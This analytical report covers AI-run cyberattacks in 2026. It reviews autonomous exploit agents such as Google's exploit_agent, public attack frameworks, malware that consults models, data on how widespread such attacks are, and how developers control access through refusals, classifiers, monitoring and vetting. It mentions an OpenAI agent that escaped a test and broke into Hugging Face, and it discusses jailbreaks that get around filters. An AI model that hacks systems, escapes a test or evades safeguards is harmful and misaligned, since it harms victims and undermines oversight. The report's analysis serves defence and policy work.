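Google says it has. On 16 November 2026, its Threat Intelligence Group described a system that found flaws, wrote exploits for them and attacked real websites with nobody directing it. Google's account is strong evidence of an unattended break-in, but weaker evidence about what happened afterwards. In nearly all the cases so far, a person chose the victims, approved the important steps or helped when an agent got stuck, as the operators of GTG-1002 did. At least two earlier cases came close to running without human direction.

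### What Google found

When a software maker patched a popular web program, a system Google calls exploit_agent used AI models to work out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google thinks attackers may find working from patches more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a patch limits the code they have to examine (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

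Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The server also held victims' data and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. Web shells are small hidden programs that let an attacker control a website. One script removed web shells left by rival attackers. The operator apparently expected to reach websites that others had already broken into, so some of the targets may have been easy.

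The victim data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code, including an instruction on where to enter API keys. The comments are decent evidence that a Russian speaker wrote or adapted the system, but someone else could have been running it.

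It is less clear how well the attacks worked. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attacker had automated everything up to gaining "unauthorised access to organisations". The stolen data supports this, although a person could have collected some of it with the other scripts. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the same finding more cautiously as an "attempted break-in". None of these three news reports gives the number of victims.

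Many of the exploits may have failed. On 21 October, software makers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. But an automated system that tried 50,000 websites and got into only one in 500 would still have 100 victims.

Google also calls these systems noisy, meaning they leave a lot of evidence. An agent with no restrictions may try every method it can generate, while a careful human intruder might try only the few most likely to work. The agent's failed requests and errors fill the victim's records, which for now makes the attacks easier to detect. Detection would matter a great deal to a spy who wanted to stay in a ministry's network for a year, but much less to someone attacking thousands of small websites, since nobody reads the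 records at many of them.

### What people still did

Somebody built exploit_agent, installed it on a server and gave it access to AI models. Somebody also wrote or collected the scripts for use after a break-in, and probably decided to focus on French websites. According to Google, nobody then had to approve an attack or tell the system what to do next.

Since the 1980s, computer worms have carried out attacks with no person directing them, copying themselves from one machine to another. NotPetya spread through company networks this way in 2017. But a worm's author has to supply the exploit in advance, and the worm becomes less useful as people patch the flaw. exploit_agent could write a new exploit each time a patch came out.

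Google's claim is also narrower than some of the coverage. Otto describes an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, but he quotes Google as saying that attackers used such tools to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That covers getting in, but not whether AI or a person then explored the victims' networks and took the data.

There is separate evidence that AI can handle some of those later stages. TrendAI (2026), the business-security division of the Japanese company Trend Micro, reported that in the first half of the year one AI agent studied a target's network and moved between its machines on its own.

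### Was it the first?

Vanderlee called exploit_agent "the first example that we identified", which is more careful than most of the headlines. Other security companies had already described attacks with very little human direction.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a man in Zhuhai, China, who had connected a DeepSeek model to an agent framework. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for systems with a known flaw and tried to break into one. When that failed, it judged that too few systems were worth attacking, chose a flaw in a more widely used program and searched for new targets. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the man after the first task.

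The agent didn't break into any systems. The second flaw it chose worked only on systems that let people upload files without logging in, and the ones it found required a login. Unit 42 says the agent failed narrowly, since systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true, but an attacker has to cope with the settings real systems have. The same man, attacking manually through other flaws, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

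A case from July is harder to dismiss. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, describes a criminal who set tasks for his AI agents by phone and then let them run intrusions "unattended". He says the operation compromised about 9,000 websites. If that description is right, Google's case was not the first successful one. But the number of compromised websites doesn't show how many decisions the AI made.

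Whether any of these attacks was unattended depends on which parts of the work a person must stay out of:

| What "unattended" could require | exploit_agent | Unit 42's case, May | Panwar's case, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody directs the AI during the break-in | Yes, according to Google | Apparently | Yes, according to CloudSEK |
| The break-in also succeeds | Yes, according to Google | No | Yes |
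| The AI chooses each target | Unclear | Yes | Not always |
| The AI also carries out the later stages | Unclear | Did not get that far | Yes, according to CloudSEK |
| Nobody builds the system or gives it a goal | No | No | No |

The last requirement is too strict to be useful for deliberate attacks, because somebody always wants the attack to happen. The accidental break-in at Hugging Face in July, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test, comes closer to meeting it.

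A more useful difference is what sets off an attack. The men in the May and July cases gave their agents jobs, but exploit_agent ran continuously, so a software maker's announcement could set off an attack while its operator was asleep. It also wrote its own exploits, while the agent in the May case used ones other people had published. In that sense, Google may well have found something new.

Nobody can be sure that it happened first, though. Google, Unit 42 and CloudSEK all learned about these operations from servers the attackers had left open. In the May case, the agent itself exposed the operation by sharing its owner's entire working folder on the internet. A more careful attacker could have run an unattended system months earlier without anyone finding it.

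### Frameworks that anyone could download

GTG-1002's operators built their own attack framework in 2025, but by late 2026 attackers could download one. Much of this software comes from developers of penetration-testing tools, and criminals can use it too.

The best-known example is ARTEX. *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026), an article for the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that its Chinese-speaking developer released the tool for "learning and research". The developer later withdrew it, but modified copies kept spreading. Attackers working with the Chinese government have also used it.

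In October, Japanese investigators examined a server behind a series of break-ins and found ARTEX on it. They had already suspected AI because of traces in victims' records. The server's targets included about 20 Japanese companies, nine in the same industry, according to GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026). The investigators then found six more servers using AI to attack mainly Japanese targets, including insurers, online shops and education businesses. The security company CrowdStrike had separately reported ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions beginning in late September.

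Investigators soon found many more suspected servers. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported in mid-November that most of the suspected servers hosted tools such as ARTEX. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates Japan's response to computer-security incidents, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Professional testers also use such tools, so a server that hosts one isn't necessarily being used for attacks, and any attacks may not have succeeded in breaking into anything.

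Google has also seen public frameworks used in real operations. One attacker used a framework called CAIRN during an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation, and another adapted one called PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October. Riley says the frameworks automated separate steps of these operations, so neither operation is evidence of a fully unattended attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published two weeks before the exploit_agent findings, advises organisations on defending against this kind of software.

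### Three attacks on Japan

TrendAI's researchers found three more exposed servers whose operators had attacked Japanese organisations without ARTEX. The operators had similar targets but relied on AI to very different degrees. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes all three cases.

In the most automated case, the attacker used CyberStrikeAI, another freely available framework, to divide the work among 44 agents. The system could carry out every stage of an attack, from studying the target to stealing data and writing a report. In a short period in October, it tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. The published account does not give the number of organisations it broke into.

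In the second case, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. Over 24 days in August and September, the attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password and stole land and business records, passwords and email data. The attacker also targeted companies' AI services, apparently to get cheap computing power.

The third attacker used AI only to write tools and scripts. This person was experienced, already had well-organised methods and had run at least six campaigns since January.

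The attacker with 44 agents left evidence of a lot of checking, while the one who worked largely by hand left evidence of theft. The May case that Unit 42 investigated followed the same pattern. Two cases aren't enough to show that less human direction makes attacks less successful, and the July case is evidence against it. But the number of agents in a framework is a poor guide to how much damage it does.

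### Malware that consults a model

AI can also operate without a person from inside malicious software. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote beforehand, so it may fail on a device the author did not expect. Some newer malware queries an AI model while running and acts on the answer.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using AI-driven malware in active operations. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025) names two of the families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. By February 2026, Google had also found HONESTCUE, malware that used Gemini experimentally to write the code for its next stage.

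PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET first identified that same month, infects Android phones and sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the malware carries it out, according to SOFX. Menus differ between phone makers, so using a model that can interpret the screen saves the malware's author from writing separate instructions for each make of phone.

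Once it is on a phone, PROMPTSPY can therefore operate with nobody directing it. But Gemini's part in the attack is small. People wrote the malware and had to get it onto the phone, and the model mostly helps it navigate the phone. The malware also depends on a commercial service, so if Google recognises the requests and blocks the account behind them, every infected phone that relies on that account loses access to Gemini. Attackers could avoid this by running a model on their own servers, as exploit_agent's operator did with some of its models.

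### What changed between April and November

In February 2026, Google said that attackers were "beginning to show interest" in building AI agents. At the end of April, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale had not yet been widely seen, but she expected them "very, very soon". *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also reported that attackers were already experimenting with at least one public framework made for professional testers.

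By August, attackers were using AI in a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes they used language models to build the exploits. Riley reports that the attackers gained an administrator's powers in one victim's network within minutes. The published accounts don't establish that the campaign ran without human direction.

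When Google published its September report, it still had not seen a fully autonomous system attack real targets. It changed its position two months later because of exploit_agent, and Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* based its headline on the company's new conclusion. That conclusion goes further than the published evidence. Google has shown that at least one attacker had a working unattended system, but not that such systems are common or that this one had many victims. Joyce's statement in April was about attacks that were fully agentic, on a mass scale and widely seen. The July operation may have been fully agentic and on a mass scale, but even in November there was little public evidence that such attacks were widely seen.

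How attackers break in has changed much less than the software they use. According to TrendAI, quoted in The Hacker News, "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", although attackers can now try thousands at once.

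## How common are AI-run attacks, and how far can the reports be trusted?

No published source gives the share of cyberattacks that AI runs unattended, or the larger share in which it carries out whole stages under a person's direction. The public evidence is mostly cases that somebody happened to catch. Two collections of these cases, Anthropic's study of banned accounts and a public list of incidents, suggest that attackers are handing more of the work to AI.

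### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied banned accounts that automatic safeguards and human investigators had identified. From a year of bans, the researchers kept the 832 accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify what the attacker did, so the sample is not random even among banned accounts. An account that Anthropic banned after two requests would probably have left too little to classify.

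The researchers matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. They found that 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools and other resources, and nearly all of those had used it to write malware.

Only 6.5% had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, but that figure doesn't measure the share of break-ins that AI ran. Many attackers never get far enough to move between machines, with or without AI. Others may have had Claude write the malware and then done the break-in by hand, where Anthropic couldn't see it.

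Anthropic also scored each account on the scale where GTG-1002 got 100, which adds together the attacker's threat, the model's contribution and the harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero anywhere makes the whole risk zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, but Anthropic wanted to know which cases deserve attention. For example, someone who uses Claude to develop working malware but has no known victim yet might score 8, 8 and 0 if each part were scored out of 10. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 16 out of 30, so the case stays visible. Guru and colleagues also give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself.

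### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. The rise appears to be mainly from low risk to medium, since almost none of the accounts seem to have been in the top categories. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analysed 793 accounts that Anthropic had banned during 11 of the same 12 months, and fewer than 1% were rated high or critical. Verizon describes what goes into the rating somewhat differently from Anthropic, so the two may not be exactly comparable.

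Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. There were about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.3 in the second. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding riskier accounts, compared with low-risk ones.

Better detection could plausibly explain a good part of the rise, though the published figures don't show how much. Anthropic was building new filters during the year. Better investigation could also raise an individual account's score, because an investigator who finds a victim has more harm to record.

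The attackers' requests also changed. Requests to list a system's user accounts, a step that usually follows a break-in, rose by 8.9%, and requests for automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. Requests for tool development fell by 12%, and those for phishing, the use of deceptive messages, fell by 8.6%. The changes are fairly small, but they fit the shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out that Google also described.

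### Skill and risk

The study found only a weak link between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of their risk score. Guru and colleagues first removed skill from the score, because otherwise they would partly have been comparing skill with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

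They conclude that an attacker's skill is a poor predictor of how much AI helps them. The number of different techniques an attacker used was about as poor a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27.

This somewhat supports the idea that AI makes up for missing skill, but the study includes only people Anthropic caught. The most skilled attackers may have avoided detection, and the least skilled may have done too little to classify. Missing people at both ends of the range tends to make a correlation look weaker than it is. The result also doesn't show that unskilled attackers broke into as many systems as skilled ones, because the score measures how worrying an account was.

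### A public list of incidents

Anthropic's study covers only Anthropic's customers, while *AI Hacking Incidents* collects published reports about attackers using any AI model. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built the list in autumn 2026 to find out how much attackers really use AI. The newsletter issue that introduced it, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026), warns that some incidents are certainly missing and others wrong.

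By 17 November 2026, the list had 289 incidents. The last column counts those in which AI reportedly carried out part of the attack instead of only assisting a person.

| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Of the 92 incidents in the last column, the list classes 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own. Those 25 labels depend on how the original reports described the attacks, and the exploit_agent case showed that a claim of full automation may be true of only part of an operation.

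The growth in the total reflects more publishing as well as more attacks. A single announcement by Microsoft and OpenAI in February 2024 supplied five of that year's 27 incidents. More publishing alone wouldn't explain why the share of incidents in which AI carried out the attack rose from zero to 45%. But publishers choose which incidents to report, and an AI agent breaking into a ministry is more newsworthy than a criminal using a chatbot to correct an email.

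The list also defines hacking broadly. All five incidents from 2023 involve faked voices or faces, including a fake kidnapping. The list counts a failed attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive as one incident, the same as a campaign against dozens of organisations. The last column therefore measures how often AI breaks into computers better than the total does.

Miessler grades the evidence for AI use in each incident:

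- "Confirmed" (146 incidents) means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says attackers used AI and has evidence such as account records.
- "Strong" (110) means that a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces, for example the style of the code.
- "Suspected" (33) covers thin evidence, including attackers' own claims.

A confirmed incident may still depend on one company's account. Only 57 of the 289 incidents, about 20%, have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. For most incidents, outsiders have to trust whoever found the case, as they did with GTG-1002.

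Miessler's second list covers 154 freely available attack frameworks. Reports link 14 of them to real attacks, by 26 groups, and seven to confirmed breaches. The other 140 haven't been linked to any reported attack, perhaps partly because investigators often can't tell which software an attacker used.

### Why the published cases are unrepresentative

AI companies can monitor only their own services. Anthropic can see what an attacker asks Claude to do, but not what the same person asks DeepSeek, or whether a program that Claude wrote ever worked on a victim. The companies also tend to publish their most striking cases. Because they sell both the models and the safeguards, they can benefit from reporting a dangerous attack they stopped, which can make the model look powerful and the safeguards look effective. But they also have a reason to stay quiet, since these reports can show that their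 products helped attackers. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger.

Security firms sell protection, so they benefit when customers worry about a new threat. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out that this gives the firms a reason to present small experiments as a major trend, and criticise both AI companies and security firms for generally keeping the underlying data private. The reported cases may still be real, and several firms have published files or technical traces that others can examine, but real cases can be unusual.

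Attackers' accounts of their own work are unreliable. A criminal extorting a company wants to seem as capable as possible, and a seller of hacking tools may add "AI" to an advertisement just to attract buyers. Other attackers have good reason to keep quiet about a method that works.

These biases mostly make AI-run attacks look more common or impressive than they are, but other biases hide attacks completely. AI companies have no record of an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own equipment. ITPro reported that UNC6508, a group linked to China, hosted its own model inside cloud systems it had broken into during a campaign against American medical facilities. Google learned of this operation, but there is no way to know how many similar ones went unnoticed.

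Victims can't easily tell whether an AI attacked them, because a command in a computer's records usually looks the same whether a person or a model issued it. Many of the best-documented cases came to light only because an attacker left a server open to the internet, so careless attackers are over-represented. The public record could therefore exaggerate the typical AI-run attack and also miss most of the attacks that happen.

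### Percentages that don't answer the question

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports an IBM finding that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches over the past year, 56% more than the year before. This widely quoted figure is the closest thing to a share of attacks run by AI, but it covers any use of AI, including faked voices and AI-written malware. A breach that began with an AI-polished email would presumably count the same as one that an agent ran entirely.

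Even the meaning of "one in four" is unclear. The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* describes it as the share of organisations that experienced an attack using AI. By that definition, an organisation that faced 500 attacks in a year would count even if only one of them used AI.

Growth rates are even less informative. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the security company CrowdStrike found an 89% rise in attacks by people using AI. Without a starting number, readers can't tell whether attacks rose from 100 to 189 or from 100,000 to 189,000.

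Another figure comes from a misreading. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, with or without AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* misreported this as AI helping hackers in 31% of breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer-security response team, then repeated the error in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon made the mistake easy by saying in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that the 31% of breaches began this way "in an AI world".

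### The evidence from breaches

Verizon's full report is more careful, and says its team has doubted for the past couple of years that attackers' use of AI would make a measurable difference. The report draws on much broader data than any AI company's. Nearly a hundred organisations, including investigators, police forces and insurers, contributed records of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025.

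If AI were making attacks more successful, those breaches should show some sign of it. Verizon compared them with the activity of the 793 banned accounts. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques that attackers had used Claude for when trying to get into a network. But phishing started about 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier and little changed over several years. Verizon suggests that AI may be helping people write better phishing messages without fooling more employees.

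This is a reasonable argument, but a steady share doesn't rule out a large effect. If 160 of 1,000 breaches begin with phishing and AI doubles the number of successful attacks of every kind, phishing will account for 320 of 2,000, which is still 16%. Verizon can't easily check whether the total has risen, because the number of breaches in its data also depends on which organisations contribute.

Verizon also tested whether AI was giving attackers unusual abilities. For each technique the banned accounts had used, it counted the known malicious programs that did the same thing. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Attackers were mostly using AI for familiar techniques, which defenders already know how to detect.

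That is good evidence that AI had not given these attackers a new class of weapon. It is weaker evidence about how much AI added to their abilities, because a technique found in 55 existing programs may still be beyond a beginner. GTG-1002 also used ordinary tools, but counting techniques one at a time misses how an attacker combines them, and Verizon acknowledges that much of the sophistication lies there.

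The larger problem is that the last of these breaches happened in October 2025, before nearly all the agent cases from 2026. Verizon joked that its assessment might be obsolete by the time it was published, and said in its press release that the data predates the latest models. The report is best read as evidence that AI had not transformed cybercrime by late 2025.

### What criminals tell each other

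Forums where criminals trade advice provide evidence of AI use that doesn't come from companies with something to sell. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, who work with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, searched a database of more than 100 million posts and collected 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained AI-related words. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others.

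They describe the reality as "prosaic". People who could already program used chatbots to check errors and write routine code. Those with little skill mostly found AI coding tools less useful than the ready-made scripts already in circulation. Criminals showed a lot of interest in chatbots advertised as having no safeguards, but said very little about whether these helped. AI made the most difference in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

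Hughes and colleagues argue that a model that writes better exploits may not help most cybercriminals much, because their work doesn't depend on sophisticated code. Criminals rent tools from one another and spend much of their time on administration, customers and getting paid. Beginners also join forums for company and status as well as knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that company. Laboratory tests would miss these social and business factors, so what experienced researchers can do with AI in a well-funded laboratory is a bad guide to what criminals will do with it.

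This is the best sceptical argument, and it applies to much of the evidence from AISI and RAND. The strongest reply is that some attackers have since done what the laboratories predicted. The hacktivist who breached at least 14 organisations and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used agents against real victims, and they did so without the criminal economy being reorganised first. But a few dozen such cases are consistent with most criminals still working as they did before.

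The forums also leave out important attackers. Hughes and colleagues deliberately studied the everyday criminal underground, not governments or serious organised crime, which have produced some of the most advanced cases. A criminal with a profitable system of agents also has little reason to describe it to competitors. The main sample stops in December 2025. The researchers later extended it to July 2026 and found that mentions of Claude rose rapidly early that year, but people may mention a tool for reasons other than using it in an attack.

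*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide between learning and doing among fraudsters. The study examined 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, up to January 2026. It arranged the communities by stage of a fraud, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the proceeds. Talk of AI had spread widely through the communities where people share knowledge, but was rare in those concerned with forging documents, exploiting banks and laundering money.

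That resembles Anthropic's finding that attackers used Claude more for preparation than inside victims' networks. However, Sundriyal and colleagues studied fraud rather than hacking, and they looked at what people discussed, which may not show everything those people did. For example, someone may ask openly how to use a chatbot and say nothing about how they launder money.

John Hultquist of Google takes nearly the opposite view. He told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and that their operations have benefited. This is an informed assumption rather than a count. It conflicts less with the forum studies than it seems to, because "some capacity" includes translating an email, so nearly every attacker could be using AI even if only a small minority let it run attacks.

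### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a random sample of break-ins, including routine ones, in which investigators recorded which stages AI had carried out and how they knew. Verizon's contributors already collect much of the basic information. If they examined 1,000 randomly chosen break-ins and found that AI had carried out at least one stage in 50 of them, the estimated share would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. That estimate would be a minimum, because they would miss cases in which AI left no recognisable trace.

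Investigators would also need common definitions. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no category for an AI system that decides what to do next or links the stages of an attack, and Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE. Without such categories, two firms may describe the same attack differently, one as an "autonomous attack" and the other as "AI-assisted phishing".

AI companies could publish how many accounts they ban for hacking each month, how many they examine, and how much of the attack the model did in each case. To tell better detection from worse behaviour, they could also run their current filters on a random sample of old records. If the new filters found many risky accounts from early 2025 that the old ones had missed, better detection would explain some of the rise from 33% to 56%.

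Comparing different groups' lists of known attacks would help estimate how many attacks nobody reports. Suppose AI companies privately know of 200 AI-run break-ins, investigators working for victims know of 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The companies have seen 30 of the investigators' 150 cases, or one in five. If their 200 cases are also one in five of all cases, the true total is about 1,000. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Noisy attacks are probably easier for everyone to spot, in which case the true total would be higher than 1,000.

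None of this would reveal much about attackers who run their own models and leave no clear traces on victims' computers. The best evidence about these attackers is probably on the servers that police seize and researchers find. Investigators would have to report what was on all these servers, including those with no AI, because at present a server with AI agents on it is far more likely to make the news than one without.

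## How do companies and governments control who can use the strongest models?

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own or authorised partners' servers. Attackers who want to use one must go through a service whose owner can monitor requests, refuse them and close the account. Developers combine several controls because each one misses some attackers and hinders some honest users.

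Limits on access hurt honest users because defenders and attackers need much the same help. A company that has just fixed a flaw may need a working exploit to check that the fix works. A criminal could use the same exploit against companies that haven't installed the fix.

### Trained refusals

Developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful. This works best on people who ask openly or who give up after a refusal. Refusals slowed many of RAND's volunteers and forced the Taiwanese operator with twelve agents to attack with weaker models.

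A model can't check what its user tells it. GTG-1002's operators lied about who they were, and the hacker who attacked Mexican agencies claimed to be doing authorised research. Honest security testers make the same claims, so a model that learns to distrust those claims will turn the testers away too.

In OpenAI's tests, the public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, such as linking several exploits together, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The version for vetted defenders, which lacks the public version's separate automatic filters, responded to 2%. The model's training therefore seems to account for nearly all of the refusals.

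### Automatic filters

Developers also use smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check requests and answers while the main model is working. These filters can catch a harmful request that the main model would have accepted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how they work on Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June. The filters block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as some requests to look for flaws in software. As a "safety margin", Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably innocent, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the filters block a request, the user gets a notice and a weaker model answers instead.

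Even an accurate filter blocks far more honest requests than malicious ones, because honest requests are far more common. Suppose people make a million security-related requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's will stop 990 malicious requests and about 50,000 honest ones, or roughly 50 honest requests for every malicious one. If catching five of the remaining ten malicious requests means blocking twice the share of honest requests, the filter will block about 50,000 more honest requests.

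Some people get around the filters using methods called jailbreaks. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were minor and only reached behaviour inside the safety margin. A universal jailbreak would be much worse because it unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by then, but Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Government testers have found weaknesses in developers' safeguards.

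### Monitoring and bans

An attacker can divide a break-in into small requests that each look harmless. An investigator who sees the whole sequence may still recognise the attack, so developers review past activity and ban the accounts responsible.

Bans usually come after the attacker has already acted. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who checked suspicious accounts once a day would not have seen the case until the takeover was complete. A banned attacker may also return with a new account or a stolen one.

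Monitoring reduces honest users' privacy. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company defending its own systems may send requests that describe flaws it hasn't fixed yet, and it would rather not leave those details on anyone else's servers. Anthropic is developing a system that would let customers keep these records on their own infrastructure while automatic monitoring continues.

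### Identity checks

Developers can give more help to users who prove their identity. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares this with the rules that require banks to identify their customers. Verification discourages criminals who rely on anonymity, and it gives investigators a person to look for if someone misuses the model.

It is much weaker evidence of what the person will do next. One member of the Changsha group had interned at a security company, so someone like that might have real evidence of professional experience. An attacker could also take over an approved defender's account. To make this harder, OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a physical security key, and Anthropic will stop accepting ordinary API keys at its lowest access level on 15 December 2026.

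These checks can exclude honest people for reasons unrelated to their work. OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region, and anyone who no longer has a qualifying key can lose approval. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

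A developer can also keep a model off public sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic gave the model to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use. The partners were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. A developer's fix can protect everyone who installs it, so a small group of organisations can protect many users.

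On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. The enlarged group had about 200 members, which would be one in a thousand if 200,000 need access.

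A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model this capable. It has since said that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the earlier statement may have been overcautious.

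In August, Anthropic found a way to share some of Mythos 5's abilities without giving people the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that uses Mythos 5 to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers can't ask the model to write an exploit, which removes much of the risk, but a list of unfixed flaws would still help an attacker. The tool is therefore safest when customers scan only their own code, as Anthropic intends.

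In October, Anthropic opened the Mythos models to people who pass the checks for its Cyber Verification Program. Within six months, access had widened from roughly 50 organisations to individual researchers with a paid subscription and proof of identity, although individuals face more restrictions than specialist teams. The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, so vetted users mostly gain looser safeguards.

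### How the two access programmes compare

OpenAI began with wider access. In February 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which let defenders apply rather than limiting access to a short list of partners OpenAI chose (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI added higher levels of access and a less restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's narrower release.

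OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May, two weeks after GPT-5.5 went on general sale. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the new model mainly to refuse less, so that defenders of critical infrastructure could carry out authorised break-in tests. The company did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Most other approved defenders got ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser filters. It could help them analyse malware or check a fix, but OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

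In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which responded to 95% of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always refused. Only customers who already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use it, and OpenAI will withdraw it from its API on 1 February 2027.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's current guide to Daybreak describe these levels:

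| Access level | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks, analysing malware and checking whether flaws are real |
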